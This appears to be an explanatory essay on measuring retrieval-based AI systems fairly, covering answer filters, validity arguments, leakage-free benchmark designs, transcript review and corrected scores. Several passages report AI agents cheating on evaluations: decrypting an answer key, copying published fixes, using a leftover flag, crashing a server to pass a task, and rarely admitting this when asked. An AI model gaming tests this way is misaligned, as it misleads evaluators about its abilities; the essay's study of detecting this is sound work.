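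In one of the Time Machine's logs, a wrong number gained support in this way. On the Nikkei question described earlier, the filter blocked the pages that held the true close, and the agent found a LinkedIn post with another day's close, 54,110.5. It searched for that exact number to confirm it, got five results repeating the same post, and gave the number as its answer. The filter was right to hide the true close, which was still in the future on the question's cut-off date, but this left the agent with only a wrong number to confirm.

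A partial fix is to hide entries that match the model's current guess as well as those that match the gold answer. No retrieved example can then agree with the guess, right or wrong, so agreement is no longer a clue to whether the guess is correct. The bias was probably small for *ThinkRetrieve*. When Singh and colleagues left the answers out of both the query and the stored vectors, accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 91.0% to 90.2%, which suggests that the guess doesn't affect the search very strongly.

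### When these effects are small

Defenders of answer filters can reasonably answer most of these objections by pointing out that the examples use yes, no and option letters, while many benchmarks have long, unusual answers. If hardly any legitimate entries share the gold answer, the filter will remove few by mistake, and the system can't infer the answer from its absence in the results.

Let c be the chance that an innocent entry matches the gold answer. The formula used earlier for the chance of at least one leak, which assumes independence, also gives the share of questions for which the filter removes at least one innocent entry. With ten retrieved entries, the results are:

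| Type of answer | c | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, equally common | 50% | 99.9% |
| One of four option letters | 25% | 94% |
| Among the most common answers in *ThinkRetrieve*'s store | 1.94% | 18% |
| Among the rarest in its filtered test | 0.065% | 0.6% |
| A long name found in one entry in a million | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

By the limit derived earlier, removing entries that don't leak answers can't change the score by more than the share of questions affected. If that share is 0.6%, these removals can explain at most 0.6 points of a claimed 14-point gain, but if it is 94%, they could explain all of it.

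The reply holds under these conditions:

- **The answer is rare among similar entries.** A low average across the store isn't enough, because similar questions often have the same answer. Lewis and colleagues' copier was right 7.0% of the time on questions with no known duplicate but a matching answer somewhere, far more often than a random training question would be.
- **The store has good substitutes.** The entries that move up should be about as useful as the ones the filter hides.
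- **The system can't list the possible answers.** A short list of options lets it look for the missing one, even if the wording of each option is long.
- **The filter leaves no trace.** The system should get the same number of entries each time, with no notice that anything is missing.
- **The evidence doesn't have to state the answer.** In lookup tasks a rare answer makes over-removal worse, because nearly every page that contains it is a page the system ought to find.

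MATH-500 meets most of these conditions for a rare answer like 35/64, but less clearly for a common one like 6. Evaluators could report results for common and rare answers separately to show whether the filter treats them differently.

### Rules that don't use the answer

A filter can avoid the bias if it selects what to hide without using the gold answer. It could compare questions, block known sources or apply a date limit, but each of these methods has its own errors.

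| Rule | Harmless entries it may hide | Leaks it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Hide similar questions | Worked examples with different answers | Reworded copies; notes that record only the answer |
| Hide known benchmark sources | Unrelated pages on the same sites | Copies on forums and other unlisted sites |
| Hide anything after a date | Recent pages with only background information | Old pages that somebody has updated |

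Filtering by question similarity works best for stores of solved problems. In a sample of 100 duplicates, Lewis and colleagues found that 81 differed from the test question by only a word or two, which a similarity rule should catch. The rest were harder to catch. For example, one test question asks on which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived, and its duplicate asks for an English island that shares its name with a 1970s folk-rock band.

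The similarity limit in *ThinkRetrieve* depends partly on the answers, because Singh and colleagues encoded each test question together with its solution. They could probably have used the questions alone, since the closest match to a MATH-500 question in the remaining store had an average similarity of 0.864 by question and 0.866 by question and solution. The limit does less harm than a filter that changes with each question, because entries missing for every question don't reveal the answer to the current one.

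Blocking by source can remove many pages while preventing few leaks. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* flagged suspicious web addresses in the search results for 994 of the 2,450 questions in MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark. Its detector found an explicit answer for only 23 of those 994. According to the paper, a dataset site may store the questions and answers separately or hide the answers, so an agent that reaches the site doesn't always find the answer.

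Date limits let through the updated pages that El Lahib and colleagues found, and later events can also affect the ranking of pages that are genuinely old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, probably because of the attention it received during the pandemic. They suggest using a simple keyword search or an older embedding model. Neither would reflect later events, but either might find worse pages.

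Lewis and colleagues didn't trust a program to recognise paraphrases, so they used matching answers only to shortlist at most 50 training questions for each test question. Experts then looked for paraphrases on that list. A developer could do the same before a test and hide only the confirmed duplicates. An unrelated problem whose answer happens to be 6 would stay in the store, and so would a page of evidence. Checking by hand is slow but manageable for a benchmark of a few hundred questions. It would still miss an agent's note containing only "the grader accepted 12", so the developer would also have to delete records of earlier runs.

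## What a score obtained with retrieval can support

Suppose a developer removes the duplicates and the old records, and the system then scores 80%. The strength of that evidence depends on what people want to conclude from it. The score could be strong evidence that a support assistant finds the right answers in a company's manuals, but almost no evidence that the model inside it reasons well.

### Validity belongs to the interpretation

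Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, a paper on educational testing, argued that researchers validate a proposed interpretation or use of a score, and not the test or the score itself. Ambitious interpretations need more support than modest ones. Kane's method is to write the interpretation out as an argument, including every inference and assumption between the answers and the conclusion, and then check how plausible each one is. For a retrieval system, the argument might be:

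1. The system answered 80% of these questions correctly.
2. It would therefore answer about 80% of similar new questions correctly.
3. It can do this because the model reasons well.

If the store contained the answer key, the opening statement is still true, but neither conclusion follows from it.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) took up the same problem for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability of interest. Following the psychologist Samuel Messick, they treat it as having several parts, such as whether the questions cover the whole ability and whether scores predict performance elsewhere. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. Of these papers, 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended,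 and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

When people disagree about what an ability is, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what it isn't, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. A benchmark designer could also state whether adapting a stored solution counts as reasoning, which would settle cases like the divisors of 720 and 360.

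Scores on other tests offer a further check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that tests of the same ability should agree to some extent (convergent validity), so results on MATH, AIME 2024 and FrontierMath should tend to rise and fall together. The pattern of agreement should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). A lack of agreement made Poolside suspicious of its coding model, which had improved on SWE-bench Pro and nowhere else. But agreement between tests is weak reassurance when the system uses one store for all of them. A large bank of solved problems could hold copies from several mathematics benchmarks, and leakage would then raise all of those scores together.

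Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" covers two different concerns: what a score means and whether it justifies a particular use. A hospital might accept that a score of 90% fairly measures how well a system looks up drug interactions, but still refuse to rely on the system because the wrong answers in the other 10% could harm patients.

### Three claims and what undermines them

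People usually want a score obtained with retrieval to show that the model reasons well, that it performs well with this particular store, or that the system will do well on new questions. A leak can make the score useless as evidence for one of these claims but hardly weaken it as evidence for another.

| What the system relied on | The model reasons well | The model performs well with this store | The system will do well on new questions |
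|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the test question with its answer | Not supported | True of this test, but only because of the copy | Not supported, unless new questions also have copies |
| Notes from marked attempts at the same test | Not supported | True when the same tasks come back | Not supported |
| A solved problem that uses the same method | Supported only if "reasoning" includes adapting an example | Supported | Supported if new questions have equally close examples |
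| An ordinary source that states the answer | Not supported | Supported | Supported if the sources cover new questions equally well |
| An answer in the model's weights | Not supported | The score is real, but the store contributed nothing | Supported only for things the model already knows |

The *ThinkRetrieve* results support the claim about its store fairly well, but not the more ambitious claim that its models learn from the structure of the examples.

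A prediction about new questions can fail without any leak. Let c be the share of questions for which the store holds something useful, A_covered the accuracy on those questions, and A_uncovered the accuracy on the rest. The score is then

S = c × A_covered + (1 − c) × A_uncovered

Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly when its store covers them and 40% when it doesn't. If the store covers 60% of the test, the system scores 70%. If the store covers only 20% of what users ask later, accuracy falls to 50%, even though every stored entry was legitimate. Such a drop is most likely when the store and the test come from the same source, as with SciQ, where Singh and colleagues stored the benchmark's own training questions.

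### Why lookup deserves credit

Looking things up is a skill, as when a doctor checks a dosage or a programmer reads documentation, and it is often the skill users want. A test without internet access may measure a system that nobody will use. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, guidance from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, acknowledges that full access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the best a model can do.

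Lookup is also difficult. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions when Chen and colleagues gave it all the documents that annotators had marked as evidence. When it had to search for them, it answered 14.6% with keyword search and 35.4% with the strongest embedding search. Part of the gap arose because the search results showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, but adding a tool for opening whole documents raised the 35.4% only to 43.6%.

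Agents also have to notice what they have found. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tracked four models after a search returned a document that supported the answer. In less than a third of cases, the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. Dammu warns that evaluations can fail to distinguish between having access to evidence and using it.

Finding an answer key takes some search skill too, but a user's new question won't have one. It therefore makes sense to give credit for lookup when the answer comes from a kind of source that would also be available in normal use.

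Memory research has a workable version of this rule. *S3Mem* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks a few records from a long history and passes them to a fixed model, which writes the answer. On LoCoMo, a conversation benchmark, it passed on about 1,073 tokens per question, roughly a sixteenth of what the reference method used. The histories are supposed to contain the answers, but the system has no access to the gold answers, evidence labels or benchmark scores while it picks records. A filter that uses the gold answer for every question would break that rule.

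### Designs that leave less to filter

Evaluators can also change the store or the questions so that there are fewer leaks to catch. The simplest change is to build the store from training questions and freeze it before the test. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* Their agents faced a mixture of ordinary questions and questions with no answer, such as those based on a false premise. They built each memory from 200 training examples, froze it, and tested it on 400 other questions. The agent could retrieve at most two stored items per question.

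Freezing prevents notes from one attempt from helping with the next, as they did with ForgeCode. It doesn't remove duplicates between the training and test questions, such as those in Natural Questions. It also prevents a test from measuring how well a system learns as it works, though such learning is the purpose of a memory like *ReasoningBank*.

The results illustrate that a good score with one store may be weak evidence of performance on new questions. Tan and colleagues combined accuracy on answerable questions and the share of acceptable responses to unanswerable ones into a single score. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, memories built from the KUQ dataset raised this score on KUQ's own test questions for all four memory methods, though only slightly for one. On another dataset, UAQFact, the same memories lowered the score for all four methods, by 0.3 to 2.8 points. Memories built from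 UAQFact transferred better, and most still raised the score on KUQ.

Using a fixed document collection avoids the problem of the web changing. To build *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it look for supporting pages. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking that the documents supported every clue. To find distractors, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected Google results for those. Anyone can search the whole collection for copies of the benchmark, which is impossible with the web. GPT-5 scored 55.9% and 70.1% with two local search tools and 59.9% with Google, so the collection doesn't seem unrealistically easy or hard.

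Building the collection meant dropping about a third of BrowseComp's questions. The dropped questions weren't a random sample, because o3 and the students couldn't gather enough evidence for many of them. The collection also can't remove answers from a model's weights. Without search, GPT-5 got 26.2% and o3 got 19.5%, which Chen and colleagues suspect may be due to training on BrowseComp.

A fixed collection also allows a cleaner test of filtering, because people have marked the documents that matter. *LiveBrowseComp* describes an experiment that removed every marked document from the *BrowseComp-Plus* index and left only irrelevant and distracting ones. Six models averaged 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% with this filtered search, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. A filtered score is therefore a poor measure of what a model can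 do unaided. The remaining documents can lead it away from an answer it would have given from memory.

Questions about recent facts make it harder for models to answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark of 335 questions, each depending on at least one obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. Extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop, because people who tried questions from both benchmarks solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

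The order of the models also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp and sixth on the recent questions. The paper concludes that old rankings no longer reliably predict performance. This is a little strong, since the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is still 0.74. With 335 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, so the order of the top four models, which scored 40.0% to 43.2%, is uncertain.

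Such a benchmark takes a lot of work to build and doesn't stay useful for long. Three people tried each question, and the designers dropped the question if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Other people checked the evidence and looked for alternative answers. Models trained a year later may already know many of the facts. The questions are also on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues' agents found copies of older tests, so evaluators still have to keep agents away from the benchmark itself.

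Rewriting old questions takes less work. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SeedRG, a method that starts with a question, its answer and its supporting documents. A language model maps the chain of facts that leads to the answer, then replaces each person, place or thing with another of the same type, such as one composer with another. SeedRG makes the same replacements in the documents and checks that the chain still has the same structure. It then asks a model the new question three times without the documents, and rejects the question if any reply contains the answer.

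The table gives accuracy before and after rewriting. Each figure for accuracy with the documents is the sum of two measures that Liu and colleagues report.

| Benchmark and condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no documents | 50.0% → 1.4% | 45.9% → 13.5% | 31.1% → 4.1% |
| HotpotQA, right documents | 83.8% → 43.2% | 93.2% → 73.0% | 81.1% → 51.4% |
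| 2WikiMultihopQA, no documents | 62.9% → 11.4% | 38.6% → 12.9% | 40.0% → 5.7% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, right documents | 82.9% → 57.1% | 92.9% → 78.6% | 81.4% → 57.1% |
| QASC, no documents | 75.0% → 14.0% | 82.0% → 17.0% | 77.0% → 16.0% |
| QASC, right documents | 93.0% → 85.0% | 99.0% → 86.0% | 98.0% → 92.0% |

Rewriting the questions removed between 67% and 97% of the correct answers that models could give without documents. But accuracy with the right documents also fell in all nine cases. The models may have been relying partly on memory even when they had the documents. The rewriting may also have damaged some questions, despite the check on the chain of facts. GPT-5 answered only 43% of the rewritten HotpotQA questions correctly when given the right documents, so some of those questions were probably flawed.

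Dammu generates questions from a knowledge graph (a database of facts about linked entities) so that each evaluation can use a new set. This avoids altering old questions, but it too depends on language models to write and check the new ones.

Private tests keep their questions off the web and possibly out of training data. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items for this reason. CAISI uses a partly private version of CVE-Bench, in which agents must exploit a known software vulnerability. But secrecy protects only the questions. The answer to a private question about a public fact is still on the web, and the test environment can also leak answers. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file that had been left accessible. On its version of CVE-Bench, GPT-4o passed one task without exploiting the vulnerability, by flooding the server with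 random data until it stopped responding. Outsiders also can't inspect private questions, so they have to trust whoever runs the test.

### Reading the transcripts

All these designs can fail in unexpected ways, so evaluators also need to look at what the agent did. A transcript records what the model wrote, the tools it used and what they returned. Evaluators can learn from it that an agent opened a walkthrough, which they couldn't tell from the score.

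Long runs produce too much text for people to read in full, and spot checks easily miss rare events. CAISI therefore has language models read the transcripts, and people check what the models flag. Its developers began with deliberately oversensitive rules, such as flagging every internet search, and used the false alarms to refine them. The reviewing models did better when they had the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. Several models reviewed each transcript, and their disagreements often pointed to an unclear rule.

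This process found few successful lookups. On 40 Cybench tasks, some of them attempted more than once, GPT-5 used an online solution three times and o3 once. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice copied from a newer version of the code. Cursor's later audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro found a published fix in more than half of the attempts. The benchmarks and setups differ, but a clean review of one model does not guarantee a clean review of the next. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits its cybersecurity tests to installing software packages and visiting approved sites.

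*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it analysed tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking systems outside the test. AISI used an automated monitor to detect cheating and checked it against known cases to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor misses some cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds.

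Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Staff therefore also review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes capability results. They know of no successful cheating that remains in those results, but manual review can't rule it out. Reviewers also can't tell from a transcript whether a model recalled an answer from its weights.

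### Correcting the score of Claude Opus 4.6

When reviewers find a leaked answer, CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if violations are rare and scoring them automatically as failures if violations are common. A third option is to close the leak and run the question again.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes two of these treatments on BrowseComp. In March 2026, Anthropic applied an improved detector to the model's results and found more of what it calls unintended solutions. In some of these, the model had decrypted the benchmark's answer key.

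In the best single-agent result, the detector flagged three more answers. Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a setup where one agent delegates research to others, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

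Both scores fell by three questions out of 1,266, but the two corrections mean different things. In the inflation formula, marking the answers wrong sets A_clean, the accuracy without the leak, to zero. The rerun measured it at 8/11, or 73%. The choice makes a visible difference to the multi-agent score:

| Treatment of the 11 flagged answers | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 1,099 of 1,266 | 86.81% |
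| Mark them all wrong | 1,088 of 1,266 | 85.94% |
| Drop the questions | 1,088 of 1,255 | 86.69% |
| Block the sources and rerun | 1,096 of 1,266 | 86.57% |

The rerun is the best of these, but it covers only 11 questions, with one new attempt at each. The 95% interval for its 73% success rate runs from about 39% to 94%. If the single agent could have found its three answers at that rate, it would have kept about two of them, and its corrected score would be close to 83.9%.

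Treating flagged answers differently in the two setups also affects the comparison between them. The multi-agent version leads by 2.8 points on the corrected scores, but the lead would be 2.2 points if Anthropic had marked the flagged answers wrong in both. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent setting, so the chart of results at different token limits mixes rechecked scores with others that may still include leaked answers.

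Anthropic corrected the scores of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the same two ways. Marking nine answers wrong lowered its single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%. In the multi-agent setup, the model still answered five of the 11 flagged questions correctly in the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Losing the other six would lower the score by 0.47 points, but the reported drop of 0.55 points corresponds to seven questions, and the reason for the difference isn't clear.

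Across the two models, 13 of the 22 rerun questions stayed correct. Marking all 22 wrong would have removed more than twice as many points as rerunning them did.

Every corrected score also depends on the detector. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had already blocked a list of sites for both searching and opening pages, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, and checked the flagged ones by hand. The improved detector still found three more cases. Correcting for them lowered the score only from 53.1% to 53.0%, so any remaining leaks probably have little effect on that score, unless the detector misses a whole category of them.

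### What to disclose

A single percentage isn't enough to judge any of the three claims. A report on a system with retrieval should also give:

- **What the store contained.** Readers need to know where the entries came from, when the developers collected them, whether they share a source with the test, and whether the system could add entries during it. For the open web, the report should name the search service, the dates of the runs and any blocked sites.
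- **The exact filter rule.** This includes how the program matches answers or questions, any thresholds, whether it consults the gold answer, and whether other entries replace the hidden ones.
- **The share of questions affected.** This is the share for which the filter changed what the model read, which can be tiny even when the forbidden sets are large. If reviewers found leaks in the transcripts, the report should give the number and say whether the evaluators marked those answers wrong, dropped the questions or reran them.
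- **Scores with and without retrieval, and with and without the filter.** They should cover the same questions and come with a margin of error.

Suppose a system scores 58% without retrieval, 72% with it, and 71% with retrieval and the filter, which changed what the model read for 3% of the questions. Retrieval added 14 points, and answers of the kind the filter catches can explain at most 3 of them. This decently supports the claim that the store helps on this test. Near-duplicates could still explain much of the gain, so a prediction about new questions needs evidence that the store covers them equally well. The 58% is the main evidence that the model reasons well, and even that score may include answers the model memorized in training.

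Some of this, such as whether the agent had internet access, takes only a sentence to report. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their posted transcripts. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setting. Published transcripts also let people check old results for problems nobody knew about at the time. Once people learned that agents could find future fixes in the version history of SWE-bench projects, outsiders went back through the logs on its public leaderboard to see how much the leak had affected the scores.
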